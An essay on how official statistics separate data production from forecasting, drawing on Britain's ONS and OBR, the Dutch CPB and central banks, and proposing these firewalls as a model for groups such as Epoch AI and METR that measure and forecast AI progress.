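# Separating data production from forecasting in official statistics as a model for groups that measure and forecast AI

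## Measuring, forecasting and the reasons to keep them apart

Official statistics are the figures on a country's people, economy and environment that public bodies compile and publish at regular intervals. In most countries a national statistical office, such as Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) or France's INSEE, leads this work. Ministers, businesses and newspapers also want forecasts of next year's figures. In some countries the statistical office makes these forecasts, while in others a separate body makes them using the office's data. The choice matters because people judge forecasts against later measurements, so an organization that produces both has some control over how accurate its forecasts appear.

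AI trend groups, which publish measured trends in AI and often forecasts as well, now face the same difficulty. Epoch AI works with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by the time they take skilled humans. Both also forecast. Such groups choose their own tasks, scoring rules and publication dates, and statistics laws do not bind them. Official statisticians have decades of experience with the conflicts this can create, and they have built firewalls, which are rules or boundaries that stop one activity, interest or funder from influencing another.

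### Statistics, projections and forecasts

A statistic estimates something that has already happened, using a stated method. For example, a town's education office counts 1,000 five-year-olds starting school this September. A projection calculates what follows if stated assumptions or past trends hold. The town's intake has been falling by 2% a year, and if that continues, it will be about 904 in five years. A forecast is a judgement of what will happen, which people can later score against the result. An official who knows that a builder will finish a large housing estate by then might forecast 960.

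Five years later, the office counts 940. This figure is the outturn, the measured result used to score a forecast. The official's forecast was 20 too high and the trend-line projection was 36 too low, so the forecast was closer. Then a head teacher finds that her school listed 15 children twice, and the office corrects 940 to 925. This is a revision, a change to a published figure because of new data, a new method or a corrected error. The revision was proper, but it made the projection the closer of the two, at 21 too low against 35 too high for the forecast.

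Official bodies define projections and forecasts differently. According to *Forecasts and projections*, a guide from Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, projections extend past data and ignore outside factors such as planned policy changes, while forecasts take those changes into account. For that reason, according to the guide, most forecasts are not labelled "official statistics", and other people may find them harder to reproduce. Under this definition, the ONS's population figures for future years are projections, but the economic forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent budget watchdog, are not. Statistics Norway calls any forward-looking calculation a projection, however improbable the scenario, and uses "forecast" only for the outcome the forecaster thinks most likely. A calculation that assumes unchanged policy, made by people who expect policy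 not to change, is therefore a projection under the British definition and a forecast under the Norwegian one.

The label "projection" matters because it affects who gets scored. The Social Market Foundation's *The ONS is too optimistic about the UK's demographic prospects*, a think tank commentary, accuses the ONS of using the word to avoid scrutiny, on the grounds that nobody can blame a mere model for being wrong. Its main example is fertility. The ONS projections based on 2016 data had British women averaging 1.79 children in 2023, but the true figure was probably between 1.41 and 1.45, about 20% lower. The commentary's author runs a firm that sells rival forecasts, which is a reason to discount the tone. But a school that planned its classrooms using the higher number would have had the same empty seats whatever the ONS called the number. Keilman (1997), in *The Accuracy of the United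 Nation's World Population Projections*, published by Statistics Norway, starts from a similar premise, that statistical agencies' projections can count as official statistics and that users should know how reliable they are, just as with observed data.

### Three separations

People who argue for "independent" numbers may have any of three things in mind, and an organization can have one without the others.

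One is the separation of measurer from forecaster, so that those who stake their reputation on a prediction do not also produce the outturn.

Another is the separation of the measurer from those it measures or who pay it. This protects against pressure over the figure itself, which can arise even when there is no forecast. The UN Statistics Division's *Official Statistics*, a chapter of its handbook for statistical offices, reports that offices in some countries frequently receive requests to emphasize some findings and suppress others, often in the name of the "national interest". For an AI trend group, the equivalent would be a request from a donor or from a company whose model it tests.

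Separating forecasters from decision-makers protects forecasts from the people who have to act on them or answer for them. Britain had no such separation in 1980. *Why restricting the role of forecasters is a bad idea* (2025), published by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and economic policy, recounts that Treasury forecasters took a very pessimistic view of that year, and that ministers overruled them and forecast a 2.5% fall in output. OMFIF agrees with part of the ministers' case, because the forecasters had made no real allowance for the recession's effect on inflation. Even so, readers of the published forecast got the government's view instead of that of its economists.

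A statistical office that is independent of ministers may still produce its own forecasts, in which case measurement is separate from decision-making but not from forecasting. When a finance ministry forecasts from an independent office's data, measurement is separate from forecasting, but the forecaster is also a decision-maker.

### What official practice allows

The field of official statistics mostly doesn't insist on separating measurement from forecasting. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), the nearest thing the field has to a constitution, never mentions forecasting. European statisticians drafted it in the early 1990s, and the UN's regional commission for Europe, UNECE, adopted it in 1992. Under its ten principles, statistical agencies choose their methods on strictly professional grounds, explain their sources and methods, keep data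 on individuals confidential, and may comment when others misuse their figures.

UNECE's *How Should a Modern National System of Official Statistics Look?*, an undated guidance note on putting the principles into practice, lists forecasting among the activities that create no conflict of interest for a statistical producer, provided the office respects confidentiality. Activities that could create a conflict include decisions about individual people or firms (permits, taxes), advocacy of specific policies, public relations for the government and involvement in political decisions. The UN Statistics Division's *The National Statistical System*, from the same handbook, adds that a statistical unit that does scenario work should be responsible for the methods and the data, but leave assumptions about policy to people outside the statistical system. Otherwise, it warns, "the credibility of impartiality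 and independence may be at risk".

Practice is just as mixed. For its *Report on the Inquiry on National Institutional Capacity to Produce Population Estimates* (2010), the UN Population Division wrote to 192 statistical offices, and most of the 79 that replied said they prepared their country's population projections. Mexico gives the task to an independent population council, and Hungary to a semi-independent research institute attached to its statistical office. Even close neighbours differ on who does economic forecasting. Statistics Norway describes it as part of its social mission, and the Nordic Labour Journal's *2018* counted 80 full-time jobs in its research department, while Sweden leaves such analysis to a separate National Institute of Economic Research. In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Monitoring Review 9/12* considered whether producers were consistent about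 which projections and forecasts they treated as official statistics.

Official doctrine strictly separates measurement from politics and administration, but is more relaxed about forecasting, which it allows under certain conditions. The UNECE note that permits forecasting also tells offices to publish on a schedule announced in advance, give notice of revisions that affect comparisons over time, release figures to everyone at once and make their methods public. An office that follows all these rules has blocked most of the ways its forecasts could contaminate its data. An AI trend group that cited the permission without adopting the rules would lack these protections.

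### How one body doing both jobs can go wrong

Suppose a group forecasts in January that its index of AI capability will reach 100 by December. The index combines two sets of tasks. In December the best system scores 120 on programming and 60 on office work. With equal weights the index is

0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 60 = 90,

and the forecast has failed. With three-quarters of the weight on programming it is

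0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 60 = 105,

and the forecast has come true with room to spare. Both weightings are defensible. Equal weights favour neither set, and the heavier weight on programming might match what people use the systems for. In general, if programming has a share *w* of the weight, the index equals 60 + 60*w*, so any share above two-thirds vindicates the group. Whoever picks the weighting after seeing the results decides whether the forecast was right, and can do it without touching a single score.

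A consumer price index takes its weights from observed household spending. The UNECE note urges caution about composite indices with "arbitrary (non-observed) weights", such as those politicians use to allocate funds. It advises that statistical offices may calculate these indices on request, but should not let them be mistaken for the office's own best estimates.

Revising a measure can have the same effect more slowly, even if nobody cheats. If staff expect an index to come out at 100 and it comes out at 90, they may look for faults. Such a search usually turns up a few broken tasks, which they remove. They would have published a result of 101 without looking. Each correction is sound, but the staff check unexpected results more closely than expected ones, so over several years the series drifts towards their predictions.

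A group that both measures and forecasts can also choose when to release its results. It can hold back a disappointing one until after its forecast is out, or rush out a flattering one before a fundraising round. To prevent this, the rules for official statistics require figures to be published on the announced date, whether the news is good or bad.

Staff who have seen an unpublished result can "forecast" it with great accuracy, and outsiders will credit them with skill. They could also make money from the same knowledge on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Forecasters do sometimes have a good reason to see unreleased figures. In one British case, the Office for National Statistics announced in January 2025 that the National Statistician had granted exceptional pre-release access to population projections due out on 28 January, so that economic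 forecasters could use them in the Bank of England's February report and the government's spring forecast. Pre-release access lets selected people see a figure before the public does. The announcement makes this tolerable, because anyone who reads those forecasts can find out what the forecasters had seen.

Scoring one's own forecasts looks like the most harmless conflict of interest, but scoring always involves choices, and a body that scores itself can make the ones that flatter it. INSEE forecast French unemployment of 8% for the first quarter of 2026 and then measured it at 8.1%, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale. Few people would quarrel over a tenth of a point. But Reuters reported on March 24, 2026 that INSEE had cut its growth forecast for each of the year's first two quarters from 0.3% to 0.2%. An evaluator could score either the earlier forecast or the later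 one, against either the first published figure or the revised one. Nothing suggests that INSEE chooses the most flattering pair, and its June 2026 outlook included a piece on how the labour force had proved "more buoyant than anticipated in 2022". INSEE's safeguard is its institutional habits, which a young organization has had little time to form.

A funder who pays for both the measurements and the forecasts can put pressure on either, but the forecast is easier to influence because no published method fully determines it. The UNECE note says that if a client offers to finance a survey on condition that the statistical office waive one of the principles, the office should try to change the client's mind and, if that fails, decline the work.

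### The case for combining the jobs

The fullest defence of measuring and forecasting in the same agency comes from Zheng Jingping (2006), of China's National Bureau of Statistics, in *Statistical analysis and forecast*. Zheng's best argument is that forecasters help find errors, because people discover a product's faults by using it repeatedly, and forecasters use data more intensively than almost anyone. If they work in the agency that produces the data, their complaints reach the people who can fix the problem, in terms those people understand, and are more likely to be acted on. Forecasting benefits too, because the people who collected the data know which series are unreliable and which movements are artefacts, and they can work with confidential records that outsiders may not see. Analysts also notice what nobody is measuring yet. Zheng credits them with prompting China's statisticians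 to define and count "workers from rural areas" as a category.

Other statisticians have found this partly persuasive. According to the Conference of European Statisticians' *Report of the forty-seventh plenary session* (1999), delegates agreed that analysis and forecasting in statistical offices had a wide range of benefits. They stressed that analysis could strengthen an office's political independence, especially in countries then emerging from communism. They also recognized the risks and agreed that "if it was done at all it needed to be done well".

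Zheng sets out the objections fairly but answers them less convincingly. Critics fear that an office with its own views will collect data that support them, and that analysis, which brings more fame, will displace the dull work of collection. To the first objection, he replies that some medical researchers fabricate results, yet nobody bans medical research. This is a fair argument against a ban, but it doesn't address the index example, where nobody fabricates anything. He also argues that statisticians can be impartial because they make no policy, but this overlooks the interest forecasters have in their forecasts once they publish them. He advises statisticians who disagree with the government to keep their view but word it so that others will accept it more easily, which illustrates the pressure his critics had in mind.

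The gains he describes are still real, and they should be larger in a young field. When nobody has settled what to measure, the people trying to predict AI progress are well placed to say which measurements would change their minds. An AI trend group that fully separated measurement from forecasting would lose some of this benefit, so it makes sense to ask which of the six narrower kinds of firewall that official bodies use would be enough.

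| Firewall | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational | Different bodies, or different units of one body, measure and forecast | Forecasters shaping the outturn |
| Release | Figures reach everyone at once, on a date announced beforehand | Convenient timing; use of unreleased results |
| Method | The measurer publishes its definitions, weights and revision policy before it sees results | Choosing a measure to fit a forecast |
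| Funding | Payers cannot attach conditions to results or cut support because of them | Yielding to funders |
| Staff conduct | People with early knowledge may not leak it or trade on it, and they declare their interests | Private gain; hidden loyalties |
| Forecast evaluation | The forecaster names the outturn and scoring rule in advance, or an outsider does the scoring | Generous self-marking |

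The index example needs only the method firewall. If the group had fixed its weights in January, it would have had nothing left to decide in December. An organizational firewall would have helped less, because a separate measuring body that chose its weights in December would still have decided whether the forecast was right. If that body had a funder who cared about the answer, the conflict of interest would have passed to it.

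## Statistics and budget forecasts in separate bodies in Britain and the Netherlands

In Britain, three organizations share the work on the public finances. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures how much the government borrowed and how large the economy was. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts both for the next five years. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, uses those forecasts to set taxes and spending. The forecasters were already separate from the ONS before the OBR began work in 2010, but the OBR's creation also made them independent of ministers.

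Robert Chote, the first full-time chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), recalls in *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* (2024) that the Treasury produced the forecasts before the OBR was created, and that they formally belonged to the Chancellor. Chancellors had mixed feelings about publishing them. A Labour government began doing so in 1947, but Rab Butler stopped in 1951 because he feared that published forecasts smacked of socialist planning. One of his successors resumed publication and another ended it, before Roy Jenkins restarted it in 1968. Alec Cairncross, then head of the government's economists, explained that ministers worried less about being wrong than about a published forecast becoming a plan, because opponents could then attack them for whatever they had failed to do about it.

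David Miles, one of the OBR's three decision-makers, told MPs in May 2026 that by 2010 people had come to see the Treasury's Budget book as something of a public relations exercise, and that a harsh judge might compare it to Soviet propaganda (Treasury Committee, *The OBR*, 2026, transcript of evidence).

### What the law gives the forecaster

The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gave the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) a legal basis. The OBR must examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances, and it has complete discretion in how it does so, provided it works objectively, transparently and impartially. According to the OBR, that discretion covers its methods, its judgements, the content of its publications and its research programme. It also has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and can require whoever holds the information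 to explain it, so it does not have to rely on ministers' own estimates of what their policies cost.

The Chancellor chooses the three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee, who make every forecast judgement, but can't appoint or dismiss any of them without the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), George Osborne, the Chancellor who created the OBR, included this veto so that nobody could doubt the forecaster's independence. In July 2026 the MPs approved Jonathan Haskel as chair, but complained that the Treasury had taken more than six months to nominate him, a delay their veto gave them no power to prevent.

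Other rules keep the forecaster out of politics. The OBR must base its forecasts on the government's stated policies, so its borrowing forecast is partly a projection of what would happen under those policies. It may not examine the opposition's plans or comment on the merits of a measure. A further Act, passed in 2024, also requires ministers, with some exceptions, to have an independent OBR assessment accompany any fiscally significant measure they announce.

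The OBR could not do this work without officials in government departments. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) describes how it prepared the October 2026 Budget forecast. On 20 July the OBR gave the incoming Chancellor a first assessment of the economy and the public finances. Over the summer its staff forecast wages, prices and interest rates, and departments used these figures to forecast individual taxes and types of spending. The OBR then questioned the officials who had produced those forecasts. An earlier edition of its *Memorandum of understanding* with the departments explains that one reason for this arrangement is that the tax authority and the welfare department hold confidential records on individuals, which the OBR's right to information does not cover.

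The OBR shares its models with the Treasury. HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists six, including the large model used for the economic forecast. Both bodies help to maintain the core of each model, and either can run it separately or build extensions. Only the OBR's three members are responsible for the judgements, which the memorandum describes as the most important part of the forecast. This division is reasonable because two teams can get very different answers from the same equations by assuming different productivity growth. However, an error in the shared equations can mislead both bodies at once.

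Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told the Treasury Committee that the OBR should have the resources to make its own tax estimates. He did not expect these to be more accurate, but said they would be more clearly separate from the government's view. About ten people at the CBO work on the basic revenue forecast. Tom Josephs, another of the OBR's three members, defended the OBR's closeness to the government. He said that because the government uses the OBR's forecasts in its own Budget, the OBR sees information that a watchdog commenting from outside would never get, and can publish much of it.

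The OBR also depends on the government for money. It agrees its budget with the Treasury, and its settlement fell from £4.35 million in 2022-23 to £4.08 million in 2024-25, on the assumption that extra work from the pandemic would ease. Laura van Geest, who used to run the Dutch planning bureau and reviewed the OBR in 2025, told the MPs that underfunding a watchdog is a greater danger than sacking its head, because everyone notices a sacking. In her review, she advised that a Chancellor who wants to make major cuts to the OBR's budget should at least tell the Treasury Committee.

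The OBR also publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers, their advisers and their private offices. A log can show that a meeting took place, but not always its outcome. The Independent's *Hands off the OBR, ministers and Treasury officials told* reported that Treasury officials and Danny Alexander, then a Treasury minister, had persuaded the OBR to alter a key report. MPs investigated after internal emails revealed the pressure, and told the government to stop interfering.

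These protections come from the OBR's own legislation and agreements, and its forecasts sit outside the rules for official statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation considered this boundary, and how the Code of Practice for Official Statistics should apply to forecasts, in its Monitoring Review 9/12. HM Treasury's *Autumn Budget 2024 Data Sources* (2024) places forecasts and estimates of what policies will cost "outside the domain of official statistics" because they are not measurements. A single chart of government borrowing can therefore fall under two sets of rules, with the statistics code covering the line up to last year and the OBR's legislation covering the rest.

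### One year's borrowing, from forecast to evaluation

In March 2023 the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £85 billion in the financial year 2024-25. A year later it forecast £87 billion. The ONS measured actual borrowing at £152 billion.

The 2011 Act obliges the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, and the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) assessed two of them. The report identifies the outturn it used as the ONS's public finance figures of 23 April 2026. It then breaks each forecast error down into four causes: policy changes made after the forecast, differences between the actual and forecast economy, ONS decisions to move items into or out of the public sector, and a remainder. The OBR calls this remainder a "fiscal forecasting difference", which covers models that fit badly and judgements that proved wrong.

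The OBR gives this breakdown separately for taxes and for spending. Netting one against the other shows what each cause did to borrowing:

| Cause of the miss (£ billion added to 2024-25 borrowing) | March 2023 forecast | March 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Policy announced after the forecast | +53 | +25 |
| Economy different from forecast | −28 | −2 |
| Items reclassified | +2 | +2 |
| Fiscal forecasting differences | +39 | +40 |
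| Total | +66 | +65 |

Unexpected changes in the economy reduced borrowing on balance. The OBR's summary emphasizes the energy price shock of 2022 and the inflation and high interest rates that followed, which raised spending, especially on debt interest. But inflation also raised wages, and with them tax receipts. Later policy explains much of the miss, and the OBR could not have allowed for it because it has to assume stated policy. Most of the rest is forecasting difference, which was as large one year ahead as two years ahead. In the later forecast, the OBR overestimated corporation tax from small companies and income tax from the self-employed, expected departments to underspend their investment budgets by more than they did, and underestimated a set of accounting adjustments by £9 billion. The split between the economy, policy and forecasting difference is approximate, because where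 the OBR lacked a finer breakdown it assumed that tax receipts grow 1.1 times as fast as the cash value of the economy.

So readers can use the OBR's own tables to reach a less flattering verdict than its summary gives. That is the main protection here, because although the OBR had no say over the £152 billion, it scores itself and has some choice in how to do it. For the five-year-ahead comparison, it mainly assessed a scenario from July 2020 instead of its official forecast of March 2020, which it had finished before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. The choice is sensible, and the OBR explains it and puts the official forecast in supplementary tables, but a body with something to hide would make the same kind of choice.

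Evaluation takes more than a year, but monthly ONS figures give an earlier warning. In September 2026 the OBR reported that borrowing in the first five months of the financial year was £77.3 billion, £8.1 billion above the path that its March forecast implied (Bunney, 2026, *Latest year-to-date borrowing estimate above March forecast profile*). Most of the excess was central government spending. Five weeks later the OBR raised its borrowing forecast. Hall-Strutt (2026), in *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, attributed the increase to inflation, interest rates and, in the near term, the Budget.

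### What revisions do to a forecast

The ONS can revise an outturn after publishing it, which changes how accurate the OBR's forecast appears. In April 2026 the ONS put borrowing for 2025-26 at £132.0 billion, and the OBR announced that this was in line with its March forecast. A month later the ONS lowered the figure to £129 billion, which, according to the OBR's *Other news*, was £3.7 billion below the unchanged forecast.

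Revisions to the size of the economy matter far more, because governments usually express debt and taxes as shares of GDP. The OBR's March 2023 forecast for debt in 2024-25 was within £22 billion of the outturn, on a total of about £2.8 trillion. As a share of GDP, though, it forecast 102.4% and the outturn was 93.2%. In the OBR's breakdown, the cash error added 0.8 percentage points and the larger economy took off 10.0:

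102.4 + 0.8 − 10.0 = 93.2.

Some of that larger economy came from unexpected inflation, but the OBR attributes much of it to revisions by the ONS. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, the ONS raised its estimates of past GDP after finding, among other things, that the country had recovered from the pandemic faster than it first thought. The same revisions made the tax forecast look worse. Receipts were £35 billion higher than the OBR had forecast in March 2023, but 2.6 percentage points lower as a share of GDP. Because the revisions raised past GDP without raising past tax receipts, each pound of GDP yielded less revenue than the forecasters had believed.

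The October 2026 outlook discusses recent ONS revisions to historical data, one of which bears on the OBR's most important judgement. Van Reenen (2026), in *Budget 2026*, writes that the ONS now estimates that output per hour has grown twice as fast since the financial crisis as it previously thought, though still only about half as fast as before the crisis. Eleven months earlier, the OBR had cut its forecast of long-run productivity growth after years of disappointing figures. The revision weakens the case for that cut but does not mean the government has more money. If the economy grew faster than previously estimated but tax receipts were the same, then it is less "tax-rich", meaning that a given amount of output yields less tax. A forecaster who raised future growth without lowering the tax yield would therefore overestimate revenue.

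Another difficulty is that the OBR sometimes completes its economic forecast before the ONS publishes its big annual revisions, which often come out at the end of September. According to the OBR's *Economic data revisions*, this happened in 2021 and 2024, and in 2024 the gap was four days. Both times the OBR judged that the new data would have left its forecast broadly unchanged. In 2026 it completed the economic forecast on 8 September, before adding the effects of Budget measures.

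In all these cases, separating measurement from forecasting works as intended. The ONS has no borrowing forecast to defend, so nobody has reason to suspect it of revising GDP to make the OBR look better or worse. If the OBR had compiled the national accounts, its staff would have had a motive to avoid a revision that made a debt forecast nine points less accurate, and the public would have had reason to doubt one that made it nine points more accurate.

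The drawback of separation is that the forecaster depends on data from an office it can't manage. The ONS's Labour Force Survey, the main source of British employment figures, became unreliable in 2023. Miles told the MPs that the resulting "foggy" picture of employment had made productivity harder to judge, and this was one reason the OBR waited until November 2025 to change its view. The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (PACAC) partly blamed the office's leaders. PACAC's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) describes a toxic culture at senior levels around the time when data such as the survey began to deteriorate, and criticizes the board for not acting. This gives some support to Zheng Jingping's case for keeping forecasters inside the statistical office, although an office whose board had failed to act on known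 problems might have ignored its own forecasters' complaints too.

### Whether independent forecasters are less biased

The case for taking forecasts away from ministers rests on evidence that their forecasts are too optimistic. Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011) examined official forecasts in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was stronger during booms. It was also stronger in countries subject to the euro area's deficit rules, presumably because a government can meet a rule more easily in a forecast than in reality. Chile, which takes key assumptions from panels of outside experts, avoided the problem. But Chile is only one country, and a government that gives up control of its assumptions may already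 be more careful than most.

Comparing the OBR's errors with those of other forecasters working at the same time is fairer than comparing them with the Treasury's before 2010, because the OBR's record includes a pandemic and a European war, while the Treasury's includes a long boom and a banking crisis. For 2024-25, the OBR's evaluation compares its borrowing forecasts with the median of outside forecasts, after adjusting for changes in definition. One year ahead, the OBR's forecast was too low by 2.2% of GDP and the outside median by 1.8%. Two years ahead, the errors were 2.3% and 2.5%. Five years ahead, the OBR's error was smaller, at 1.2% against 2.1%, but only because its very large errors on taxes and spending nearly cancelled out. Outside forecasters have no reason to please ministers, so errors of a similar size suggest that political pressure didn't cause the OBR's, but one financial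 year is a very small sample.

The OBR's productivity forecasts have a longer record, and a less favourable one. In 2010 the OBR assumed that British productivity growth would return to a little over 2% a year. It has since cut that figure to about 1.7%, 1.5%, 1.3% and, in November 2025, 1%. Miles counts five reductions in all. If revisions were equally likely to go up or down, five in a row would go the same way only one time in sixteen. Over five years, the gap between 2.2% and 1% growth comes to about 6% of output per hour, enough to reduce tax revenue substantially. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has accused the OBR of an optimism bias, and these revisions make the charge hard to dismiss.

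Miles replied that the OBR had been right to wait for clearer evidence each time, particularly when a change would materially affect the fiscal outlook. City economists can change their minds about productivity without forcing a Chancellor to find billions of pounds. His defence of caution is reasonable, but it implies that the forecast's consequences affect when the OBR changes it. Those consequences remain even when ministers have no part in the forecast, and a forecaster who waits for certainty before reporting bad news will tend to report it late.

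Van Geest told the MPs that independent bodies are less inclined "to look at the bright side of life", and Frankel's figures give her some support, since they show how governments behave when they forecast for themselves. Miles claimed less for the OBR, saying that its forecasts need not be much more accurate than other people's but are unbiased and open to inspection. All this evidence concerns separating forecasters from politicians, and it does not show whether separating forecasters from statisticians improves anything. To test that, a researcher would have to compare countries where one office does both jobs with countries where each job has its own office, and check whether revisions in the combined offices tend to move the outturn towards the forecast.

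### The Dutch planning bureau

The Netherlands has kept statistics and forecasting apart since 1945, when it set up its planning bureau, the CPB. The bureau's first director, the economist Jan Tinbergen, had spent most of the previous sixteen years studying business cycles at the national statistics office, CBS. In 1936 he had built one of the first mathematical models of a whole economy. Although the country's leading forecaster had trained at CBS, the government put him in charge of a separate bureau.

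The new bureau's purpose explains why it didn't. The government wanted help drawing up a national economic plan, and a 1947 law gave the bureau the task of preparing it. To write a plan, economists have to make assumptions about what ministers will do and work out the effects of different choices. The same staff could hardly have done this and also reassured the public that the employment figures were independent of the plan.

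The two offices still needed each other, but their interests differed. Planners want a usable figure before ministers meet, while statisticians want to wait until the returns are in. If the planners lose patience, they can estimate the missing numbers themselves, which leaves the country with two sets of figures for the same quarter. Separate offices therefore cooperate best when it is clear which office is responsible for which figures. In the Netherlands, CBS publishes the outturns and the CPB publishes the forecasts.

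The Dutch also divide work that the OBR does alone. Van Geest explained to the Treasury Committee that the government must use the CPB's forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates, but makes its own budget forecast. The CPB publishes a budget forecast too, so people can compare the two. A separate body, the Council of State, then decides whether the government has kept to its fiscal rules.

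| Task | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the economy | ONS | CBS |
| Forecast the economy | OBR | CPB |
| Forecast the budget | OBR | Finance ministry, with a second forecast by the CPB |
| Judge whether the government meets its fiscal rules | OBR | Council of State |

The CPB uses this freedom to disagree with ministers about their own plans. When a recent government set aside money for a rapid increase in defence spending, the CPB forecast a lower figure, explaining that it assumed the government could not hire people or buy equipment fast enough to spend it all. The OBR also allows for underspending, but the law ties it more closely to stated policy. Van Geest suggested that the OBR could also publish a "standstill" scenario, showing what it would cost to keep public services as they are. The OBR was uncomfortable with the idea, but Ireland publishes such a scenario, and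 Van Geest thought nobody in the Netherlands would consider it political.

She thought the Dutch arrangement had made her job easier. If the CPB found that spending would be 202 against a ceiling of 200, it reported the number and left the Council of State to decide whether the excess was acceptable. In Britain the OBR both produces the official budget forecast and declares whether the government is likely to meet its rules, so the press can report that the OBR has left the Chancellor no room, even though, as she pointed out, the government chose the rules.

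### Criticism of the OBR and the Treasury Committee's response

The Treasury Committee opened its inquiry in December 2025, after the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned because outsiders had obtained a Budget report early. By then, some of the OBR's critics believed it had too much power. According to Chote, they complain that it frustrates ministers' legitimate ambitions and reinforces a Treasury orthodoxy that holds back growth.

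The complaint comes from "headroom", the margin by which a forecast meets the government's fiscal rules. The main rule requires the government to balance its day-to-day budget by 2029-30, so whether a Chancellor is complying in 2026 depends entirely on a forecast. Commentators call positive headroom a pass and negative headroom a failure. Miles agreed that people read too much into the result. He told the MPs that headroom of plus £5 billion might mean a 51% chance of meeting the target, and minus £5 billion a 49% chance. His numbers were only illustrative, but they are roughly right. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of £65 billion, about the size of the misses for 2024-25, the chances would be 53% and 47%.

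The Institute for Fiscal Studies suggested replacing the single number with a set of traffic lights covering wider measures of fiscal health. Van Geest was sceptical because the Dutch had tried something similar. The CPB assesses parties' election promises, and in one round it replaced decimals with arrows pointing up or down. The parties soon learned that a gain of 0.1 was enough for an upward arrow. Elmendorf preferred to keep a simple rule and build in a margin, such as a target of 100 plus or minus 5%. The OBR included an analysis similar to the traffic lights in its spring 2026 forecast, although Josephs admitted that the outbreak of conflict in the Middle East had overshadowed it.

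Economists on the left have a more technical objection, about fiscal multipliers, which measure how much a package of tax and spending changes adds to demand. The New Economics Foundation, a think tank, and others argued that the OBR had set its multipliers too low for the spending increases of October 2024, and so understated their benefits. The OBR tested this against growth in 2025 and concluded that its multipliers were unlikely to have been too low, at least in the first year. It promised to look again as more data arrive. The critics also say that the OBR assumes the effects fade too quickly, which can't be tested with one year of data. The OBR was evaluating its own work, so its conclusion shouldn't be final, but anyone who disagrees can check it against the same ONS outturn data.

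In their conclusions, published in September 2026, the MPs rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence, and observed that many calls for reform come from people who want to spend more. In the Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), the chair, Meg Hillier, dismissed the idea that the OBR has a "stranglehold" on the Treasury. She argued that its forecasts matter so much because Chancellors choose to operate on very thin margins. This answers the charge of overreach well enough, but does less to answer van Geest's point that a body which both produces the official forecast and applies the rule to it will be blamed however wide the margins are.

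The committee recommended that the OBR produce an additional ten-year forecast, which would have no bearing on the fiscal rules. Elmendorf had supported the idea because spending on education or infrastructure may bring benefits only after the five-year forecast ends. Van Geest also saw advantages in a longer horizon, but doubted that anyone could predict the gains from education precisely enough to count on them in a budget. Some witnesses warned that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go, and the OBR's record on productivity supports this. The MPs accepted the warning but still recommended the forecast, to start a debate about the long term. They also asked the government to find time for Parliament to debate the OBR's fifty-year projections.

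## Central banks that compile statistics and forecast from them

A central bank combines jobs that, in Britain's public finances, are split among the ONS, the OBR and the Treasury. It compiles statistics on banks and credit, forecasts the economy, and uses the forecast to set interest rates. Interest rates affect prices only after a delay, so the people who set them have to act on a forecast. The forecast depends partly on how much commercial banks are lending and what they charge, which the central bank requires them to report.

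In a typical month, commercial banks send returns to the central bank's statisticians, who check them and publish totals for deposits and loans. Economists in another department combine these totals with the statistical office's figures for prices and output, and forecast the next two or three years. A committee then votes on the interest rate.

This looks like a recipe for conflicts of interest, but central banks rarely measure the things people judge them on.

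| Figure | Euro area | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Eurostat | ONS | Bureau of Labor Statistics, Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| GDP | Eurostat | ONS | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
| Bank deposits and lending | European Central Bank | Bank of England | Federal Reserve |
| Industrial output | Eurostat | ONS | Federal Reserve |

A central bank that misses its inflation forecast therefore can't revise the inflation figures to match. The division isn't complete, because the Bank of England supplies financial data for the ONS's national accounts, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the Federal Reserve's output index in several components of GDP. But the conflict of interest mostly concerns statistics on money, credit and, in America, industrial output.

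### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Article 5 of its statute requires it to collect the statistics it needs, with the help of national central banks, from national authorities or directly from businesses. An EU regulation of 1998 lists the subjects the ECB may cover, such as banking, payments and the balance of payments, and lets it write binding reporting rules. The ECB can fine firms that ignore them. *Central bank statistics as part of official statistics*, a journal article on the European system, explains that central banks want these powers because new financial products appear all the time, and a central bank that had to wait for legislation or for another agency to make them a priority would be setting policy without data on them.

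The ECB and the EU's national central banks have also adopted a code, the *Public commitment on European Statistics by the ESCB*. Under it, statisticians alone decide on methods and on the content and timing of releases. They announce release dates in advance, give notice of major changes in method, and issue figures separately from policy statements. They must also limit and disclose any early access to the figures. In September 2025, the ECB described the commitment as equivalent to the code that Europe's statistical offices follow.

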